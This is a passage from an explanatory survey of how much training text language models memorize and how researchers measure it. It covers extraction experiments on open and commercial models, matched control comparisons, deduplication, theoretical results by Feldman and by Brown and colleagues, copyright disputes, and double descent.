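The researchers then tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in those data. The table shows the percentage of passages they extracted.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42 | 2.57 |

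The choice of test alone changes the result by a factor of four. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages published after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero, so the higher figures don't come from a test that accepts almost anything.

Much more text could be extracted from larger models. With up to five edits allowed, the number of extractable passages in *The Great Gatsby* was 240 for Llama 2 7B, 535 for the 13B model and 4,324 for the 70B model. An exact-match test would have missed 1,606 of the 70B model's passages. Most of those could not have appeared exactly, because at least one of the correct tokens was not among the 40 most probable. The differences were typically small, such as a space after a dash, and may exist because several editions of the book are in circulation.

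The number of extractable passages grew 18-fold while the number of parameters grew tenfold, but larger models do not necessarily store more per parameter. A passage counts as extractable only if the model can encode it in about 10 bits or fewer, so a model can store most of the information in a passage that isn't counted. A moderate increase in stored information could therefore make many more passages extractable. Consistent with this, many passages that could be extracted only near-verbatim from the smaller models could be extracted exactly from the larger ones.

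### Whole books

The amount of text that can be recovered varies widely between texts, which average rates don't show. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public parameters, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some books, such as the first Harry Potter novel.

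Researchers can score any passage on an open model, but commercial models usually return only text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue books from their openings and compared the output with the originals. They counted only long, unbroken stretches of near-verbatim text. The table shows the share of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered from each model in one run, in August and September 2025.

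| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Each run used different settings, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have stored. GPT-4.1's run ended in a refusal after the first chapter, so its low score may be due more to its safeguards than to its memory. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered nearly all of two books in copyright and two older ones, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

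Extracting a famous novel from a model is consistent with the capacity estimates. At 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up about 38 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters can store.

A model's capacity limits how common extractable passages can be. Llama 3 70B was trained on 170 to 200 times as much information as it can hold, so it could keep at most 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of its training text word for word. If OLMo 2 32B has a similar ratio, the 2.57 per cent measured on Wikipedia can't be typical of its whole corpus, unless many of the extractable passages are copies of one another or are easy to predict without being memorized. The texts researchers test, such as encyclopedia articles and famous books, are probably memorized far more often than an average web page.

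### Does the output prove that the model stored the text?

Besides the example of 2 to the power of 100, Morris and colleagues use an experiment on ordinary text to show that a model can output a training text without having memorized it. They trained models on 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Cutting the pages to 64 tokens turned between 1 and 2 per cent of the sequences into duplicates, which they also removed. They then prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding gave the other 32.

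Models trained on very small datasets reproduced every training sequence. As the dataset grew, the share they reproduced fell, but not to zero. It settled at almost exactly the rate at which the same models completed 10,000 sequences they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that when the training set is large enough and has no duplicates, all successful extraction comes from generalization.

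This result is convincing for the conditions tested, since a fixed capacity leaves fewer bits for each sequence as the dataset grows. But developers don't remove every duplicate from real training data. Meta's rule for Llama 3 could leave thousands of copies of a line, and models memorize repeated passages most readily. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the passages extracted from commercial models come from generalization, and knowledge of English couldn't plausibly be enough to predict a whole novel.

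Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and listed the 50-token sequences for which a model produced the next 25 tokens correctly. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

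The training data still contained slightly different versions or shorter pieces of most of these sequences. Other sequences followed a simple pattern, such as counting, so the model could work out how they continued. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages that shared shorter runs of tokens with the listed sequences, the model could still complete only about 1 per cent of them.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with OLMo-2-1B. The sequences the model completed included many software licences and other standard notices. Such texts exist in many versions. If a licence differs from the deleted version only in its copyright year, an exact-match filter leaves it in the data, and a model trained on it can still learn nearly everything in the deleted version.

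Liu and colleagues also built training sets to teach a model a particular text without including it. In one version, the model trained on many short overlapping fragments of the target, none long enough to count as a match. The model could then recite the target word for word. They did this for six texts. They point out that nobody can produce such fragments without already having the target. The information about the text still came from the fragments in the training data.

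Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of training text count as training text for this purpose, because the model has seen the content. They make the same criticism of Morris and colleagues, who removed identical sequences but not similar ones. An unknown number of the unseen sequences may have closely resembled training sequences. A model could have completed those from memory, which would make generalization look more successful than it was.

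The removal experiment supports this reply, since the stricter filter reduced the remaining completions from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. Someone who searches a training corpus for a passage and finds no exact match still can't conclude that the model wasn't trained on it.

### Setting a threshold with a matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues agree that reproducing a training text does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. To illustrate this, they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, 3,000 passages from its training data and asked it to repeat each one. It repeated 70.1 per cent of them correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages newer than its training data. The first result therefore reflects copying from the prompt, not memory.

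The same comparison works for rigorous tests if researchers choose both sets of passages in the same way and run an identical procedure on each. A training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than its predictability alone can explain.

To turn this into a test with a known error rate, they score *N* unseen passages as controls. For each training passage, they then compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with at least as high a score}}{N+1}$$

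If the passage was unseen and came from the same kind of source as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *N* + 1 scores. Researchers who claim memorization only when *p̂* is at most 0.1 per cent will therefore be wrong about such a passage at most 0.1 per cent of the time. With 5,000 controls, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest-scoring control to meet this threshold.

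Their main example compares 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2 32B's training data, with 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The prompt always had 50 tokens, but the ending had either 10 or 50. With greedy decoding, the model produced 7.54 per cent of the 10-token endings from its training data exactly, or 377 passages. The controls gave a false-positive level of 1.84 per cent, equivalent to about 92 passages in 5,000. Dividing one by the other gives

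$$\frac{1.84}{7.54} \approx 0.24$$

so about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions are what predictability alone would produce. The calculation doesn't identify which of the 377 passages these are. A study that tested only training text would have counted all of them as memorized.

With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 37 of the training passages (0.74 per cent). It also reproduced one control passage, giving a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent. Even that is an overestimate, because the control passage turned out to contain text that was also in the training data. Long endings distinguish memorization from guessing better because they contain more unpredictable choices. A model may guess the last ten tokens of a sentence that ends in a common phrase or a familiar name, but guessing fifty would take similar luck several times in a row.

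When Cooper and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at about 0.1 per cent, a 10-token ending must have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, but a 50-token ending needs only 0.0000089. After subtracting that rate, they find memorization in 1.06 per cent of passages with the short endings and 2.64 per cent with the long ones, although greedy decoding had matched ten times as many short endings as long ones. They criticize several studies for counting short matches without controls, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which counts any run of five words or more.

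The comparison is reliable only if the two sets are similar. An entry about an event in 2022 may share its facts with hundreds of other pages in the training data, so a model could complete it without having memorized the entry itself. An entry from 2024 is less likely to share its facts with training pages. The controls would then be too hard to predict, the threshold would be too low, and more than 24 per cent of the short matches could be false. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched controls can have this effect. Controls that contain training text instead raise the threshold and hide some real memorization.

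### Memorized, but too improbable to extract

A single book has no population of similar books from which to draw thousands of controls, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a book that the same author published after the model's training ended. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books and used the highest score in the newer one as the threshold for the older one. This threshold has no guaranteed error rate because it is only the highest score from one book.

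Newer books can quote older text, so the researchers first had to check the highest scores. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Leaving these quotations in would have set the threshold far too high.

The final thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹, for *The Da Vinci Code*, down to 10⁻²⁷. A passage at 10⁻²⁷ takes only 90 bits to encode, compared with about 150 for ordinary prose. None of the author's own passages in the newer book exceeded the threshold, so a passage in the older book that exceeds it is more predictable than the author's style and subject alone would make it.

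The table shows how much of each book passed its threshold, and how much still passed when the threshold was 100,000 times higher.

| Book | Above its threshold | Above 100,000 times its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | One passage | Not reported |

Most of the evidence doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, is a useful check on the method, since a threshold that counted half of any older book as memorized would be worthless. The book was also in the training data, but the model had memorized effectively none of it.

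Passages at these thresholds are far too improbable to turn up through sampling. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term *extractable memorization* for passages that pass the threshold from the matched comparison and that someone could generate within a realistic number of attempts.

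If a realistic number of attempts is 100,000, for example, a passage is extractable only if the model produces it with a probability of at least about 3 in 100,000 per attempt. At that probability, the model can encode a 50-token passage in 15 bits. Allowing up to five edits raises the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 12.3 per cent to at least 18.7 per cent. With exact matching, over half of the book is memorized but not extractable.

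The same figures suggest that luck doesn't explain why a model outputs a training text. Choosing at random from Llama's 128,000 tokens has about a 10⁻²⁵⁵ chance of producing a particular 50-token passage. A good language model does far better than that even on text it has never seen, so researchers need controls. A passage extractable within 100,000 attempts is at least 10¹⁶ times more probable than the most predictable passage in any of the control books.

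### Why extraction gives a lower bound

Once researchers exclude text that a model could have predicted without memorizing it, the amount they extract is a lower bound on the amount stored. A passage they fail to extract may still be stored, because a different prompt, a different way of choosing tokens or more attempts might have produced it. In the OLMo experiment, changing how the researchers read the same model's probabilities raised the extraction rate from 0.61 to 2.57 per cent. Even the higher figure is a lower bound, because beam search can miss near-verbatim copies.

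Extraction also doesn't count passages that a model has only partly stored, or facts that it can state only in different words from the training text. The number of extracted passages therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's capacity is in use, and a low number isn't evidence that the rest holds general knowledge.

Counting words or tokens can overstate how much a model has memorized, since part of any extracted passage was predictable from a knowledge of English. Adding up passages that share wording would also count some of the same stored information more than once.

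A model can store much more about its training text than anyone can extract. Morris and colleagues trained some models from which they could extract no training text beyond what was in the prompt, yet a simple test based on code length still distinguished training sequences from unseen ones, with a score of 0.97 out of 1.

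## Which texts does a model memorize when it cannot memorize them all?

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, even though its capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, would come to only about 0.017 bits per training token if divided evenly.

If the model's capacity were divided equally among the tokens in its training data, a novel of 100,000 tokens would get about 1,700 bits. Storing the whole novel at 2.5 bits per token takes 250,000 bits, which is about 150 times that share but only a millionth of the model's capacity. A thousand such novels would use 0.1 per cent of the capacity, and the average number of bits per token available for the rest of the corpus would hardly change.

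Lack of space doesn't explain why a model memorizes one book and not another. Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks formatted for training language models, has about 200,000 titles. If each took 250,000 bits, the whole collection would use about a fifth of the model's capacity. But Lemley and Cooper found large differences between books. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Llama 3.1 70B generated hundreds of pages of the novel almost word for word. Given the opening of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in its training data, it generated a different story. That story did name the book's hero, whom the prompt didn't mention, so the model had retained something about the book.

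### Repeated text

Training reduces the number of bits needed to encode all of the training data, so storing a passage helps more if the passage appears more often. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 61-word passage about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, a standard collection of web pages. The passage is about 80 tokens long, so at 2.5 bits per token, encoding every copy separately would take about 12 million bits, while storing the passage once takes about 200. Storing a passage of the same length that appears only once has no net benefit, because it takes 200 bits to save 200.

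Lee and colleagues searched four datasets for runs of 50 tokens that appeared more than once and for near-duplicate documents. They found near-duplicates by comparing short runs of tokens in two documents, then checking that edits to less than a fifth of one would turn it into the other. A search for identical documents would have missed two pages advertising flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, that were nearly identical except for the places and dates.

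| Dataset | Content | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated 50-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The creators of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933.

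The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without the duplicates. In text generated without a prompt by the model trained on the original data, over 1 per cent of tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Removing the duplicates reduced this share about tenfold. The models trained on the cleaned data also predicted other text at least as well, so memorizing the repeated passages had brought no general benefit.

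Carlini and colleagues tested the same models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) and confirmed that removing duplicates reduces memorization. Passages that were frequent in the original C4 were still memorized more often after the cleaning, at least to some extent. They suggest this is because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text always misses some duplicates, and because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate. The experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which models completed many passages after the removal of every exact copy, is consistent with this explanation.

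Repetition probably also explains much of why models memorize famous books more than obscure ones. The Books3 copy of the first Harry Potter novel is the British edition, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the text with American spelling. That suggests the training data also contained the American edition, or long extracts from it. Nobody outside Meta can count the copies, because they don't have access to the data.

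### Rare text

Duplication can't fully explain which texts a model memorizes, because models also memorize some passages from data without duplicates. Morris and colleagues looked at which sequences a model with 20 million parameters memorized most when its training data had no exact duplicates. They gave each sequence a rarity score, which is high when its words rarely appear in the rest of the dataset. Among sequences with any measurable memorization, the model memorized those with rarer words more strongly.

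The dataset was mostly English, but 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The sequence with the highest rarity score, a piece of Japanese, had the third-highest memorization. The model could reproduce all of it from a single token. (The paper's text gives the size of the dataset as 260,000 sequences and its captions give 65,536. The first is more plausible, because the researchers describe the model as trained past its capacity, and 65,536 sequences could fill it only at about 17 bits per token.)

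Part of this pattern follows from how Morris and colleagues measure memorization. A model can't save more bits on a sequence than the reference model needs to encode it. If the reference model needs 3 bits per token for ordinary English and 8 for Japanese, a model can save at most 192 bits on a 64-token English sequence and 512 on a Japanese one of the same length. Storing the Japanese sequence also takes more capacity, so the model saves no more per bit of capacity.

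Training may add to the effect, because each step changes the parameters more when the model predicts a token badly, and a rare language stays hard to predict for longer. The embedding table also has a separate row for each token. If a token appears in only one training sequence, no other text pulls its row in a different direction, so the row can help identify that sequence. This would explain why a single token was enough to make the model reproduce the Japanese text, but Morris and colleagues did not test this explanation.

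When the same researchers trained a small model on random sequences, the code lengths were close together, so the model had learned about the same amount of each sequence. For text, the code lengths varied far more. Some training sequences had very low values, and there was a long tail of high ones. A real model therefore probably stores more about some sequences than others, as the results for books also suggest.

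### Measuring the effect of a single text

A low code length may come from seeing a particular page, from seeing hundreds of similar pages, or from general knowledge of the language. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang and colleagues separate the first cause from the others by asking how much worse the predictions would be if that page had not been in the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates their definition as

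$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

where *x* is the text, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on a random subset *S* of the data, and *L* is the model's accuracy on *x*. The first average covers models whose training subset included the text, and the second covers models whose subset left it out. If the first group predicts 80 per cent of a page's tokens correctly and the second predicts 45 per cent, the page's counterfactual memorization is 0.35.

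This measurement requires more than one model. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used 400 models trained on different subsets of the data. The texts with the highest scores were mostly unusual in form, such as text in capital letters, tables, bullet lists and passages in several languages. This agrees with what Morris and colleagues found by a different method.

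Text that appears many times in a dataset can have a counterfactual memorization close to zero, even if every model can recite it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 copies of a software licence. A random half of the data still contains about 500 copies, so leaving out one copy makes almost no difference. To measure the effect of the licence, researchers would have to leave out all the copies together, including the slightly altered ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model learned something from that one document, but a model may also have stored the text of a document with a low score.

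The method also requires training hundreds of models, which limits it to small ones. Zhang and colleagues say their models and datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3's, and they expect larger models to memorize more interesting examples.

### Why an accurate model may need to fit single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorizing an example that appears only once can be necessary for accuracy. His argument concerns classification, in which a model learns to label examples, such as by naming the species of a bird in a photograph. He counts an example's label as memorized if the trained model usually gets it right but would usually get it wrong without that example in its training data.

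Suppose the examples fall into many small categories, and the label of one category can't be worked out from the others. In photographs of birds, a category might be one species seen from an unusual angle. When a category appears only once in the training data, the algorithm can either memorize its label or guess. Memorizing helps if more examples from that category turn up later, but it is almost useless if the category is so rare that it will probably never appear again. A single example isn't enough to determine how rare the category is.

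Feldman gives a general version of this example. There are 1,000 training examples, two possible labels, and two groups of categories, and each group accounts for half of all examples.

| | Uncommon categories | Extremely rare categories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Categories expected exactly once in the training data | 184 | 500 |
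| Error avoided by memorizing their labels | 9.2 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |

A guess is wrong half the time, so memorizing the label of one uncommon category lowers the error by 0.05 percentage points (half of 0.1). Memorizing all 184 such labels lowers it by 9.2 points. The other 500 labels barely reduce the error, but the algorithm can't tell them apart from the useful 184, so it has to memorize all 684 to get the full benefit. It then still makes errors on 34 per cent of new examples, mostly from categories it has never seen, compared with 43 per cent if it guesses on those 684 categories.

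Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples it gets wrong})$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a category that appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen category and *n* is the number of training examples, then

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

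In the example, τ₁ is 0.00027. An algorithm that guesses gets about 342 of the 684 single examples wrong, and multiplying 342 by τ₁ gives the same 9.2 percentage points.

Frequencies in real data often roughly follow Zipf's law, where the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Feldman calculates that with 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their category. In a problem with two labels, guessing the labels of these examples raises the error 4 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is 8.5 per cent.

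The proof assumes that the labels of different categories are hard to infer from one another, that learning one example improves predictions for the rest of its category, and that many categories have a frequency near 1/*n*. If every category is either common or extremely rare, ignoring examples that are the only one from their category barely reduces accuracy. Fitting a label that turns out to be wrong can also be worthwhile, but only if that label was more likely to be right than any alternative.

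Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image datasets. Removing memorized examples from the training data lowered accuracy on new images. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training data and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare examples. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this literature, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

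For a language model, the closest equivalent of a label that nothing else predicts is an isolated fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Rules of grammar and arithmetic are different, because many texts give evidence for them. Under its assumptions, Feldman's theorem shows how much accuracy a model would lose by leaving isolated facts out, and that the loss falls on rare subjects. It doesn't show that a language model has room to store every such fact, because it sets no limit on the model's size. The results for DeepSeek's two V4 models fit this, since the smaller one was much worse than the larger one at factual recall but almost as good at reasoning.

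In practice, training also falls well short of fitting every fact that appears once. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on random numbers, and even after three exposures it had learned less than a fifth of the information in them.

### Why accurate learning can require irrelevant detail

Memorizing a label takes only a few bits, but for some tasks an accurate model must store nearly everything in many of its training examples, including details that will never be useful. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*

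One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each category has its own random string of, say, 1,000 bits. A training example gives a category, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit. A test question gives a category and the beginning of its string up to another random point, and asks for the next bit.

If the training data contain only one example from a category, that example reveals about 500 bits of its string on average. A later question needs just one of them. But the algorithm doesn't know during training where the question will stop, so it has to keep all 500. Brown and colleagues prove that a model whose error is within ε of the lowest possible must store at least

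$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1 - h(2\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits about such an example on average, where *d* is the length of the string and *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. For a string of 1,000 bits, a model with the lowest possible error must store 500 bits. Accepting one percentage point more error reduces this only to about 430. With 1,000 equally common categories and 1,000 training examples, about 368 categories appear exactly once, so the most accurate model needs some 184,000 bits for them.

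Random errors in the examples add irrelevant detail. Suppose one bit in ten is wrong. With only one example from a category, the algorithm can't tell which bits are wrong, so it has to store them along with the rest. Someone who already knew the correct string would still need about 235 bits to describe the errors in a 500-bit example. This information doesn't help answer any question, but Brown and colleagues prove that, for long strings, a model that comes close enough to the lowest possible error rate must contain almost all of it.

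This proof holds for any learning algorithm and any kind of model, but it assumes that the categories are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. The researchers call this a significant simplification for natural language, but they believe weaker results would hold without the assumption, as long as useful and useless details are hard to tell apart.

The result also depends on having little data for each category. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, hardly any of the 1,000 categories would appear only once, and the algorithm could find many of the errors by comparing examples. In some of the tasks, an exponentially smaller model could reach nearly the same accuracy if it had enough data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds that memorization is necessary in certain simple tasks when the algorithm has only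 one relevant example.

The theorem doesn't cover extraction, but in separate experiments on artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered an average of over 97 per cent of the bits in individual examples, using only the outputs of small trained classifiers.

These theorems don't imply that large language models store most of their training text. Llama 3 8B can hold less than a thousandth of the information in its corpus. If web text were like the task with random strings, a model that small would be far from the lowest possible error. Language models still predict new text well, largely because sentences share grammar, phrases and subjects, an overlap the proof assumes doesn't exist. The theorems are more relevant to names, dates and numbers, because seeing those on one page often doesn't help a model predict them on another.

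### The counting argument in copyright disputes

The calculation for a single novel shows that an average can't establish that a particular work is missing from a model. This weakens the legal argument, based on the gap in size, that a model is too small to contain copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2025 reply by Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who argue that if a model can generate long passages of a book word for word, then the model encodes at least those passages, whatever happened to the rest of its training data.

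Two European courts reached different conclusions in 2025 about whether a model contains copies. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music-rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its output. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases concerned different models, kinds of work and national laws, so the courts did not decide the same question. Comparing sizes could hardly have settled the German case, because a 400-token lyric takes only about 1,000 bits to encode. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in related lawsuits, and Cooper expect American courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can easily extract it.

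## Do models generalize because they run out of room?

Morris and colleagues suggest one theory of how language models come to generalize. When a model can no longer store its training examples one by one, it has to share information between them, and the shared information also helps with new examples. Suppose a model has to learn all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each answer is one of 199 possible numbers and takes 7.6 bits, so listing them all takes about 76,000 bits. A model with room for only 20,000 bits couldn't store that list, so to get every sum right it would have to use something the sums have in common, such as a method for adding digits and carrying. That method takes far fewer bits than the list, and it also works for sums that aren't on it.

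If models generalize because they run out of room, then generalization should begin when the training data exceed the model's capacity. A model with spare capacity should memorize its training data and do badly on new data.

### Text that outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues looked for the change in small models they had trained on increasingly large datasets of deduplicated 64-token sequences from FineWeb. As a dataset approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on unseen text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the predictions quickly improved. The turning point came at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model. This is roughly where one would expect it, since at 4 bits per token, 100,000 sequences take up 26 million bits, which would fill a model with about 7 million parameters.

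Unintended memorization, measured against a larger reference model, first rose and then fell as the dataset grew. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models replaced details of particular sequences with more general knowledge.

The fall may partly come from how the researchers measure memorization. They count only the bits a model saves beyond what the reference model saves. Suppose a small model has stored 20 bits about a sequence, but its general knowledge of English is worse than the reference model's, which adds 30 bits to its encoding of that sequence. Its score for the sequence is zero, although the 20 bits are still stored. An appendix also describes the total as levelling off near capacity, as it did with random data. The two descriptions may differ because they rely on different reference models, since the researchers also used one of the same size as the model they were testing.

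A model also learns more about English from more text, whether or not it has reached its capacity. And if these runs lasted a million steps, like those on random data, the model saw each sequence about 20,000 times in a dataset of 100,000 sequences, but about 200 times in one of 10 million. So as the datasets grew, the share of the data that could fit in the model, the variety of the text, and the amount of repetition all changed together.

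### Telling training text from new text

The same experiments produced a rule for membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to guess that a text was in the training data if its code length is below a cut-off. Morris and colleagues scored this method with F1, which combines the share of these guesses that are right with the share of training texts found. A score of 1 is perfect, and they treat 0.5 as random guessing.

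Their rule predicts the score from the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The score is close to 1 for a small dataset, falls along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows, and approaches 0.5. (The formula in the paper divides capacity by dataset size, which would make the score rise with more data. With the ratio the other way up, the fitted constants give the curve that the paper describes.)

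They fitted the rule to small models, then tested it on two larger ones. For each larger model, they calculated how much data should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and trained it on each amount. The last column assumes that the paper counts its datasets in 64-token sequences.

| Predicted score | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters | Training tokens per parameter |
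|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.9% | 98.0% | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 71.1% | 65.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.55 | 54.6% | 53.4% | 7.0 |

The rule's predictions were accurate at both ends of the curve and less accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest. The paper describes the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, but the two for 0.75 were about 4 and 9 points too high.

For models trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter, the rule predicts a score of 0.5. We could not then use the code length of an average training sequence to tell whether the model was trained on it. This extrapolates a long way from 7 tokens per parameter, but it is plausible because capacity per sequence keeps shrinking as data are added. The prediction also applies only to the average sequence. Llama 3 70B has 214 training tokens per parameter, and the closely related Llama 3.1 70B can still reproduce a Harry Potter novel.

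The ratio of data to capacity is a good guide to how much a model retains about a typical sequence, but it doesn't show whether losing details of its training data makes a model generalize.

### Why error can peak and then fall

Morris and colleagues connect the turning point in their text experiments with double descent. Statistics textbooks describe error on new data as falling and then rising as a model grows, because a model that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible also fits accidents of its training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing past the point where it fits its training data exactly. According to the survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), later experiments found double descent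 in transformers that translate text, and also when researchers trained a model for longer instead of enlarging it.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the peak occurs because a model that can only just fit its data has only one way to do so, and random errors in the data can then badly distort its predictions. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may settle on a smoother fit.

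Double descent also appears when the model stays the same and the data grow, which is the form that Morris and colleagues report. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies it in a model that multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results. With *d* parameters, *n* examples, and inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution, random errors of variance σ² in the training answers add the following amount to the average squared error on new examples:

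$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ if } n > d+1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ if } n < d-1$$

The second formula assumes that training picks the smallest parameters that fit the data exactly. With 100 parameters, the added error is as follows.

| Training examples | Added error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

(With fewer than 100 examples there is a further error, because the data don't fully determine the true pattern.)

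The added error peaks when the data and the model are evenly matched, and it falls to about σ² whether the number of examples drops from 90 to 50 or rises from 110 to 200. Predictions improved in Morris and colleagues' experiments when the data outgrew the model, and in Belkin and colleagues' experiments when the model outgrew the data. The theory that models generalize for lack of room explains only the first result. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that models well past the peak can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the training data about equally well, so a larger model doesn't necessarily use its extra room.

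Morris and colleagues also found double descent, a second fall in error, on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. It again occurred where the data began to exceed capacity. No model can do better than 11 bits per token on unseen tokens of this kind. Any loss above that comes from overconfidence, when a model gives high probability to continuations it has memorized and low probability to the ones that actually occur. The second fall on random data must therefore mean that the models became less overconfident. Some of the improvement on text may have the same cause.

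Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, found similar overconfidence in networks that classify images into ten categories. They gave every training image a random label, so the best possible prediction was a probability of one tenth for each category, which takes 3.3 bits per image. Near the peak, normally trained networks needed 12.5 bits. They then trained networks of the same width with random noise added to each step, and averaged the probabilities from many of them. This average needed 3.3 bits, and the peak disappeared. They take this as evidence that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network, but they say the full cause of double descent is still unsettled.

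Large language models may never pass through such a peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that common practices such as stopping training early may prevent it.

### Two meanings of "grokking"

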